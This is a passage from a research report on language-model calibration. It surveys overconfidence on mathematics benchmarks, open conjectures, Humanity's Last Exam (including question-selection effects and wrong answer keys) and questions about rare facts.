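That low, flat AUROC was partly due to ties. The model used only a handful of confidence values, so many right and wrong answers had the same one. Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the number the model wrote with an average of the digits it could have written, weighted by the probability it gave each. This raised AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.66 to 0.83 and hardly changed ECE. With this average, AUROC was lower on harder problems, between 0.77 and 0.79 on the AIME sets, but the drop is small compared with the rise in ECE from 11 points on MATH-500 to 73 on AIME 2026.

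The three groups got different results for how correctness-only reinforcement learning affects the ranking. Averaged over each group's mathematics benchmarks, the AUROC of verbalized confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.73 in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and from 0.64 to 0.78 in the tests by Fan and colleagues, but fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in those by Ma and colleagues. The groups used different prompts and training set-ups, so the effect may depend on these details. Average ECE fell in all three, but Ma and colleagues point out that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. During their training run, the model's mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

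Token-level results also depend on which tokens researchers count. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of computing confidence on three sets of arithmetic word problems. Using only the final answer produced more overconfidence than using the whole written solution, which gave a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset. This fits the finding by Michael and colleagues that an answer's probability mostly reflects the working before it.

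### A separate model as the judge

In all these tests, the model judged its own work. A process reward model is a separate model that reads a solution step by step and scores how promising it looks. If self-assessment alone caused the overconfidence, a process reward model might stay calibrated on hard problems.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer that other researchers had found to be the best of the small open ones. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote solutions to MATH-500 and to the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. To find the true chance of success at a given step, the researchers had the same model finish the solution many times from that point and counted the correct endings. They then compared this share with the scorer's estimate:

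| Model that wrote the solutions | Pass rate, MATH-500 | Scorer's ECE, MATH-500 | Pass rate, AIME | Scorer's ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 27.9 | 0.4% | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 23.7 | 2.7% | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 15.5 | 9.3% | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 9.8 | 8.9% | 35.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 47.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 11.0 | 14.1% | 50.8 |

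The scorer's calibration error was larger on the AIME than on MATH-500 for five of the six models, and nearly all of the AIME error was overestimation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, overestimates accounted for 71% of the squared error on MATH-500 and 97% on the AIME.

The exception is the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never solved an AIME problem. The scorer was slightly less wrong about this model's AIME solutions than about its MATH-500 solutions, and was most wrong about the AIME solutions of the model that solved the most. This is probably because very weak solutions contain errors the scorer can detect, while a stronger model's wrong solutions look sound. The scorer's input also doesn't identify which model will finish the solution, although the chance of success depends on it.

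Overestimates like these have a cost when software uses them to decide how often to try a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. With C = 99%, a problem with p = 0.14 needs 31 attempts, but a scorer that puts p at 0.99 will ask for one. In the experiment, the uncorrected scorer allowed R1-Distill-Qwen-7B an average of 1.0 attempts on MATH-500 and 1.2 on the AIME, and the model solved 14% of the AIME problems. When it always made 64 attempts and the scorer picked the best, it solved 27%. So the scorer could still pick out better solutions to the same problem when its probabilities were badly wrong, at least for this model. The other five gained less on the AIME or, in one case, nothing.

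Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the scorer on 500 other problems from the MATH collection, using each model's measured success rates. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this cut the scorer's ECE on the AIME from 50.8 to 6.9 points. Simpler corrections, which apply one fixed rule to every score, typically failed on the AIME.

### Newer models on proofs

These models are small and, by late 2026, old. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had larger models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and 12 points for Gemini 3.1, from early 2026. The best of these models could therefore be trusted on this task when they were most confident, but results from a single task don't show whether the error would grow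 on harder proofs.

### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied problems without known answers. On 12 August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked for conjectures that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half moderately well known. The model then gave a probability of success for each.

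Until 1 September, the same model worked on all 100, with access to the literature, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the researchers had all the proofs verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

Thirteen conjectures dropped out. Eight had already been settled before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it was drawing up the list. Three others weren't clear true-or-false questions. For the last two, the model found answers that worked only because the question as written left out a condition. One allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation hold trivially.

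That left 87 conjectures, of which the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Its mean forecast was 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% every time. ECE was 51.3 points, and AUROC was 0.714.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
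| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

In the first four rows, the forecasts were too high by 45 to 57 points, with no steady trend. Subtracting about 50 points from every forecast would have brought them fairly close to the results. Among the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, the model settled four (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%).

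Some of the failures came from mistaking progress for a solution. The model estimated an 85% chance of solving a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain numbers, but couldn't prove either condition.

The overconfidence is far too large to be bad luck, but the evidence for good ranking is weak. With only nine successes, the AUROC is very uncertain. The Hanley–McNeil approximation estimates its variance from the AUROC itself, A, and the numbers of successes, m, and failures, n:

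variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Applied here to A = 0.714, m = 9 and n = 78, it gives a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The lower end is barely above chance.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the conjectures as independent. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of related conjectures, a pair and a trio, and one idea settled each group. The model therefore had closer to six separate successes. Khaitan and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole groups of related problems, using the 92 conjectures that were still open when the model made its forecasts. Their interval runs from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level.

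The comparison between 23.5% and 7.1% is similarly fragile. Even if the forecasts had carried no information, there would have been about a 7% chance of four or more of the nine successes falling among those 17 conjectures. That figure was calculated for this report and again assumes independence.

The researchers also didn't fix how much effort went into each conjecture. If the model worked harder on those it thought promising, its forecasts would appear to rank the conjectures more accurately than they did. Eight of the nine successes were in the lesser-known half of the list. This imbalance doesn't explain the ranking, since AUROC within that half was 0.73, but it leaves almost no evidence about the better-known conjectures.

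The results also can't show whether the model recognises conjectures it has almost no chance of settling, because no forecast was below 50%. Recognising these may be easier than ranking a shortlist of promising ones, so AUROC over all open conjectures in the field could be higher than 0.714.

Choosing conjectures by their forecasts can also increase the measured overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of settling each of 1,000 conjectures. It correctly forecasts 10% for 900 of them but forecasts 60% for the other 100. Its mean forecast is 15%, so it is overconfident by 5 points overall. If it lists only the conjectures with forecasts of at least 50%, the list will contain just the 100 mistakes, and the measured overconfidence will be 50 points. Selecting by forecast can't create such a gap in a perfectly calibrated model, because its 60% forecasts would come true 60% of the time.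 The 51 points measured here therefore probably overstate how overconfident the model is about open conjectures in general.

The forecasts also measure confidence before the model answers, whereas the competition tests measured confidence in a finished answer. Moving from the AIME to open conjectures therefore changes the kind of confidence as well as the difficulty. Forecasts are still the more useful measure for a mathematician deciding what to work on, who would want a shortlist of the problems the model gives the highest chance of settling. This evidence suggests that the model would settle about one in ten of the problems on that list.

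## Expert-level exams and the effect of selecting questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) accepted an expert-level question only if leading models had failed it, whereas the list of open conjectures held only problems that the model expected to settle. Calibration errors on HLE are very large, with many above 80 points. Selecting questions that models failed inflates these errors, because it can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Wrong answer keys for some questions also inflate them.

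### Building and scoring the exam

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how they made the exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions.

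The submission system first tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tried questions without an image on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. The public set has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are mathematics and 76% require an exact answer.

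During testing, a model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and records the stated confidence. If the response doesn't state one, o3-mini records 100%, which treats the model as certain of its answer.

GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with an RMS calibration error of 89 points, and o1 got 8.0% right, with an error of 83. Both were among the models used to filter the questions. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, got 25.3% right, with an error of 50.

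### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* now has 55 entries. The top score is 54.80%, with a calibration error of 39, whereas the top score on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025 was GPT-5's 25.32%. The table shows a selection of models, including several from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results of May 2026 whose scores haven't changed since:

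| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32% | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56% | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20% | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 25.32% | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37% | 67 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.64% | 72 | 94 |
| o3 | 20.32% | 34 | 54 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.32% | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.52% | 77 | 82 |
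| Nova Pro | 4.40% | 80 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.72% | 89 | 92 |

The last column is a rough estimate of mean confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and RMS error. The estimate is close if a model is overconfident by a similar amount at nearly every confidence level, because its RMS error is then close to its average overconfidence. If the amount varies a lot, the estimate is too high.

Models near the top of the leaderboard generally have smaller errors. Every model below 10% accuracy has an error of at least 69, while the models above 30% have errors between 20 and 57. But higher accuracy alone can reduce the error, as in the mathematics tests. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 25 points and the error fell by 21. Estimated mean confidence rose slightly, from 94% to 97%, so the newer model's smaller error seems to come from more correct answers rather than lower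 confidence.

The calibration errors in the table come from models some way behind the strongest of late 2026. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the organisers launched in September, Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%.

### Nearly equal accuracy, very different errors

Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. The model in second place on the leaderboard got 46.50% right with an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.44% right with an error of 51. Further down, o3 has an error of 34 at 20.32% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has an error of 72 at 21.64%. The accuracy figures have margins of about two points, so the difference in accuracy within each pair is too small to be reliable.

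For o3, there is an explanation. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed the low error when they added the model to Scale's leaderboard and investigated whether o3 really knew when it was wrong. They compared its error with the error it would have had if every confidence had been a random number from 0 to 100. They also ran the same prompt on the school word problems of GSM8K, which all the models found easy:

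| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | Error with random confidence | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% |
| o3-mini (text only on HLE) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% |

o3 did no better than random numbers, and the others did much worse. Its confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between the confidence level and the share of right answers. Most of its advantage came from stating lower numbers on an exam where nearly every answer was wrong. On GSM8K this habit hurt it. o3 was underconfident by about 13 points there, with a calibration error of 24, while the other three had errors of 3 or 4.

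The table also gives the slope of the line of confidence against accuracy for each model. Between GSM8K and HLE, o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29, a slope of 0.38. The slope was 0.28 for o4-mini, 0.08 for o1 and 0.05 for o3-mini. o3's average confidence therefore fell the most relative to its drop in accuracy, but its confidence on individual questions would have been little help in finding its mistakes within the exam.

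The wording of the prompt matters too. When Han and colleagues asked the models to justify their confidence, o3's mean confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its error dropped from 24 to 9, even though o3 didn't write the justification.

(The published errors seem to run slightly low. An RMS error over all the answers can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 85 points for o1, but its published error is 83. The other three models show the same discrepancy, of one to three points.)

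The second-placed model's error of 20 is harder to interpret. With accuracy a, confidence drawn at random from 0 to 1 gives an expected RMS error of about

√((0.5 − a)² + 1/12)

which is 29 points at an accuracy of 46.5%. The formula may be a few points too high for this leaderboard, since it gives 41 for o3 where Han and colleagues measured 36. The model still probably beats random numbers. That doesn't show that it can pick out its mistakes, since a constant 66.5% would also give an error of 20, and the leaderboard doesn't include AUROC.

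### How selection by failure creates overconfidence

All the models on the leaderboard are tested on questions that earlier models got wrong. A hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions helps show how this affects calibration. A model answers half of them correctly on every attempt and the other half correctly on 60% of attempts. It can't tell the two halves apart, so it states 80% confidence on every question. It is right 80% of the time over the whole pool, so its overconfidence is zero.

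Now let the model try every question once, and keep only the ones it fails. It never fails a question from the first half. From the second half it fails about 200, and these become the exam:

| Questions and attempt | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, any attempt | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The 200 failed questions, first attempt | 0% | 80% | +80 |
| The 200 failed questions, fresh attempt | 60% | 80% | +20 |

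Scoring the original attempts would be uninformative, since the selection guarantees that all of them are wrong. A fresh attempt removes that guarantee, and accuracy rises to 60%. Further attempts don't close the remaining 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, because the selection kept only questions from the harder half, while the model's stated confidence still matches its average accuracy across both halves.

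A model that could tell the two halves apart would state 100% confidence on one and 60% on the other. It would state 60% on every question in the exam and stay perfectly calibrated. Selecting questions that models fail therefore doesn't worsen the calibration of a model whose confidence matches its chance of success on each question. It does reveal which models can't tell the halves apart, and makes them look worse calibrated than they would on an ordinary mix of questions.

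Repeated failures strengthen the effect. Suppose that the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a pool of questions, so the average is 50%. Among questions that a model has failed k times in a row, the average chance of success on the next attempt is

1 / (k + 2)

or 33% after one failure and 12.5% after six. A model that stated 50% throughout would be perfectly calibrated on the pool but overconfident by 37.5 points on the questions with six failures. Text questions for HLE had to get past six models. Those models weren't six copies of one model, so the formula exaggerates the effect to the extent that they fail on different questions.

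The Center for AI Safety and colleagues acknowledge that HLE's low scores are partly by design. They explain that the models used to filter the questions score above zero mainly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and they advise against reading much into small changes near zero.

The submission figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the overconfidence selection could explain. The models failed the questions in about 13,000 of 70,000 submission attempts, or 19%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of those right, as it does on the exam, and all of the remaining 81%, it would be right on 90% of all submissions. With a mean confidence of 97%, it would be overconfident by 7 points on the whole pool, compared with about 51 on the exam. This is the most favourable case, because the model would surely miss some of the other questions, and the 70,000 attempts may include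 several versions of one question. Still, the model could be only modestly overconfident on expert questions in general, even though users who give it only questions that other models have failed will see the larger error.

### Which comparisons escape the effect

The selection effect applies in full to the models used to filter the questions. *HLE*'s first four results are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which had all already failed these questions, except for some multiple-choice questions that one of the four was allowed to get right. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied this effect with 18 earlier language models and four datasets, using a procedure that removes examples that are easy for a chosen model. It warns that such a dataset may overstate a task's difficulty when it is used to test the same model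 that filtered it.

The filtering also affects models that took no part in it, though less. They learn from much of the same text as the filter models, so they tend to fail the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't a filter model, yet it scored 8.5% with an error of 73. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8% with an error of 75.

The effect weakens as models improve. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose a later model solves the first half every time and the second half 90% of the time. It can't tell the two halves apart either, so it states 95% confidence on every question. On the questions the older model failed, it is right 90% of the time and so overconfident by 5 points, compared with 20 for the older model. Kelly and colleagues give a real case in which old failures matter less. They looked for easy questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising,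 and the five best models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

The developers of later models have had access to the public questions. If some answers were in the training data, a model's accuracy on the exam would overstate its ability elsewhere, and its calibration error would probably be too small. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this.

Comparisons between models on the same questions are safer. Selection lowered the accuracy of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to about the same level, so it can't explain why o3 has a calibration error of 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of 72. Four of the six models used to filter the questions came from OpenAI and one came from Google, so if the filter affected one of the two more, it was probably o3.

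Tests whose questions were not chosen using model failures avoid this effect. They include LifeEval, as well as the law-school logic puzzles and the AIME, which were written for people. Overconfidence grew with difficulty on all of these tests, so the pattern doesn't depend on HLE. The selection effect can still return if a researcher studies a model's confidence only on the problems it got wrong, since those are a selected set like the 200 in the example.

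### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence is scored as badly overconfident. Selecting questions that models fail makes wrong keys more common, because a question with a wrong key looks like one that no model can solve.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys and that a model answers 80% of questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. It fails about 190 of the 950 sound questions. It is also marked wrong on all 50 of the questions with wrong keys, assuming its answers never match those keys, although it answers about 40 of them correctly. The filter keeps these 240 or so questions, which raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

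HLE's reviewers could have caught such questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to check every solution in full. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions with human reviewers and an AI system. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

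The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, estimate lower rates: experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as faulty, which accounts for most of the difference from FutureHouse's 29%. The organisers argue that a single reviewer can miss an old paper or an unpublished laboratory result that supports the answer. This is a fair objection to the 29%, but even 15.4% would distort the calibration figures.

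Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured the distortion. Their team at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, had experts check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrections affected only the written solution, which has no bearing on the score. The last two columns below cover the questions where the researchers changed the wording or the answer. All results are for text-only questions:

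| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Error, all questions | Accuracy, changed questions | Error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55 → 46 | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66 → 57 | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 |
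| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

Across all questions, the corrections raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points and lowered calibration error by 7 to 10 points. Faulty questions therefore accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of each model's original calibration error. Mean confidence barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from crediting answers that the old key had marked wrong.

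The corrections also left the differences in calibration between models intact. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking both scored 30% on the original exam, but their calibration errors were 11 points apart. After the corrections, their accuracies were within a point of each other, and their calibration errors were still 11 points apart.

GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed questions right after correction, compared with 43% over the whole set. The example predicts this, since a wrong key lets questions into the exam that models can already solve. Clearer wording may also have made some questions easier, and Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers as supporting evidence when checking and repairing questions, which could have biased some corrections towards those answers. However, the 689 uncertain questions may include more wrong keys, in which case the errors measured after correction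 are still too high.

When a question's wording was at fault, the models were 2 to 11 points less confident before the repair than after it, so their confidence reflected the defect only slightly.

Easier exams also have wrong answer keys, though fewer. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys, which is 1.2% of all the questions but 91% of the disputed ones. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. An analysis of confident mistakes on MMLU could therefore include many right answers. Wrong keys also make error ranking look worse, because they place some highly confident right answers among the errors.

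The organisers of HLE now maintain a revised version, HLE-Rolling. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard's note on the release of 17 September 2026, they had spent a year cleaning it up with internal checks and outside experts, and had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. Correcting a wrong answer in the key reduces calibration error, because models get credit for confident right answers. Replacing a question they can solve with one they can't lowers their accuracy, probably by more than their confidence, which increases the error. A model's calibration error could therefore rise or fall between versions of the exam even if the model hasn't changed.

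## Rare facts

Extra reasoning can help a model solve a mathematics problem, but it rarely helps with the birthplace of a little-known basketball player, because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes training data in which a few facts appear very often and most appear seldom, and notes that failures on the rare ones persist as models grow. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites several studies in which extended reasoning made models give more wrong answers and decline fewer questions.

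Unlike a hard mathematics problem, a question about a rare fact may contain an unfamiliar name that signals its difficulty. *TailNLG* (2026) found that language models have higher perplexity, meaning that they assign the text lower probability, on obscure entities such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel than on well-known ones such as London. If a model's confidence also reflected this difference, it could fall as fast as the model's accuracy.

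### Measuring rarity

Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears in it. PopQA, a widely used set of questions about people, places and works, uses monthly Wikipedia page views. *TailNLG* counts the statements about an entity in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts the language editions of Wikipedia that cover the entity.

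All of these measure how well known the entity is, but a famous person can have an obscure birthplace. Ni and colleagues therefore also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For questions about who performed a song, this count had an average correlation of 0.31 with accuracy across six models, compared with 0.16 for the song's popularity. For questions about film directors, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

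Researchers can directly count how often an entity appears in training data when the data is open, but searching for its name misses passages that refer to it in another way. *LMEnt* (2025) is a toolkit that links training passages to the entities in them. For 40% of moderately common entities, it found at least 20 more correct passages than a text search did.

### Better ranking with more overconfidence

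An early test seems to contradict the idea that overconfidence grows on rare facts. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) concluded that models judge their own knowledge better on less common questions, whether their confidence is stated in words or taken from token probabilities.

The researchers first tested four models on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. They then compared common and uncommon questions on just the two versions of GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 and Mistral often refused questions containing names. One set of 1,513 questions asked for a celebrity's mother or father. The other covered the same family ties but named the less famous parent and asked for a child. The models marked each answer "certain" or "uncertain". To measure token-level confidence, the researchers averaged the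 log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and chose a cut-off.

Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. ChatGPT's verbalized alignment rose from 62% on parents to 68% on children, and its token-level alignment rose from 77% to 88%. But alignment depends heavily on accuracy. ChatGPT got 13% of the children right, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have scored 87%. The researchers also chose a new token-level cut-off for each set, so the 88% doesn't show how well a cut-off from the parent questions would have worked on the children.

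AUROC allows a fairer comparison. With only two confidence levels, it is the average of two shares: the right answers marked "certain" and the wrong answers marked "uncertain". For token-level confidence, it follows approximately from the published rank correlation r and the accuracy p:

r = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

The table gives the results, with overconfidence calculated as the share of answers marked "certain" minus accuracy:

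| Model and questions | Accuracy | Marked "certain" | Overconfidence | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, parents | 54.8% | 63.6% | +8.8 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, children | 15.4% | 39.8% | +24.4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, parents | 57.8% | 77.1% | +19.3 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT, children | 13.2% | 43.7% | +30.5 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Error ranking improved on the less common questions, a lot for verbalized confidence and slightly to moderately for token-level confidence. The raw token-level correlations fell only because accuracy was so far from 50%. Verbalized overconfidence still grew. Treating "certain" as 100% and "uncertain" as 0% is crude, but other values wouldn't reverse the result. ChatGPT's share of "certain" answers fell by 33 points and its accuracy by 45, so its mean confidence fell by less than its accuracy for any fixed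 percentages assigned to the two words.

The two findings are therefore compatible. The unfamiliar names seem to have helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones, but the models still marked far too many answers "certain". ChatGPT was wrong in 37% of its "certain" answers about parents and 71% of those about children.

Rarity may not be the only cause. Models often struggle to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned. Some parents also have several children, so a correct answer may have been marked wrong because it named a different child from the one in the answer key.

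### Films, songs and basketball players

The 2025 study by Ni and colleagues compared three larger sets of questions: who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The subjects become less popular in that order. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by token-level overconfidence in points:

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94.2%, +4 | 71.9%, +23 | 35.0%, +44 |
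| Llama 3 8B | 71.5%, +19 | 36.4%, +43 | 13.4%, +47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.1%, +42 | 25.5%, +52 | 9.8%, +65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0%, +54 | 11.7%, +67 | 4.2%, +74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.9%, +41 | 24.7%, +62 | 7.4%, +75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.7%, +44 | 18.5%, +66 | 7.8%, +72 |

Overconfidence grew at both steps for all six models. Between films and players, ChatGPT's confidence fell by 20 points while its accuracy fell by 59, or about 0.33 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B was slightly more confident about players than about films.

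The researchers computed confidence by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which inflates these figures. Once a model has begun a name, the remaining tokens are often easy to predict. If the first of four tokens has a probability of 20% and the other three are close to 100%, the average is about 80%, although the probability of the whole name is only about 20%. Sampling agreement gave much lower numbers. On test sets that the researchers had partly rebalanced between right and wrong answers, wrong answers averaged 77% token-level confidence and 32% sampling agreement.

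Confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones on the basketball questions, unlike in the 2024 test. For the three Qwen2.5 models, the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each topic, songs and players, so guessing would classify half of them correctly. With a cut-off chosen on separate answers from the same set, token-level confidence correctly classified 82% to 85% of the song answers but 63% to 70% of the player answers.

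This is probably because a model that doesn't know a player's birthplace can guess a big city. When ChatGPT named the wrong birthplace, only 13% of its answers were distinct, compared with 82% when it named the wrong performer. Guessing a big city is sometimes right, and nothing about the city's name distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

The three sets differ in the kind of fact as well as in rarity, so comparisons within each set are useful. The table shows how closely accuracy and confidence followed the popularity of the film, song or player. The correlations are averages over the models and control for two other popularity measures:

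| Set | Popularity and accuracy | Popularity and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Films (six models) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Songs (six models) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Basketball players (three models) | 0.10 | 0.19 |

For films and songs, popularity correlated less strongly with confidence than with accuracy, as one would expect if confidence fell too slowly on rarer items. For players, popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Qwen2 7B was more confident about famous players, but its accuracy didn't correlate with their fame. These correlations don't show how large the overconfidence was at each level of popularity.

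### Popular wrong answers

When a model doesn't know a fact, it often names something better known than the right answer, such as a more famous director. In *Popular but Wrong*, this happened in roughly 40% to 80% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the question set. Models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned it alongside the subject of the question. For ChatGPT, this correlation was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs, but only 0.04 on basketball players, whose names seldom appear with any city.

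Ni and colleagues then trained a small network on answers marked right or wrong, to turn token-level confidence into a better estimate of whether an answer is correct. This cut ECE from 36 to 5 points but left AUROC at 0.84. When they also gave the network the number of documents mentioning both the subject and the model's answer, AUROC rose to 0.88. So the document counts contained information about mistakes that the model's confidence lacked.

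Models can be more overconfident when they pick a popular answer than when they pick an obscure one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option the model had picked. Mean confidence stayed between 54% and 59%, while accuracy was 45% for the least popular picks and 3% for the most popular. Overconfidence was therefore about 10 percentage points for the least popular picks and more than 50 for the most popular. The 3% depends on how often the most popular option was correct in these questions, so it doesn't apply to ordinary exams. When "None of the above" was correct, the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

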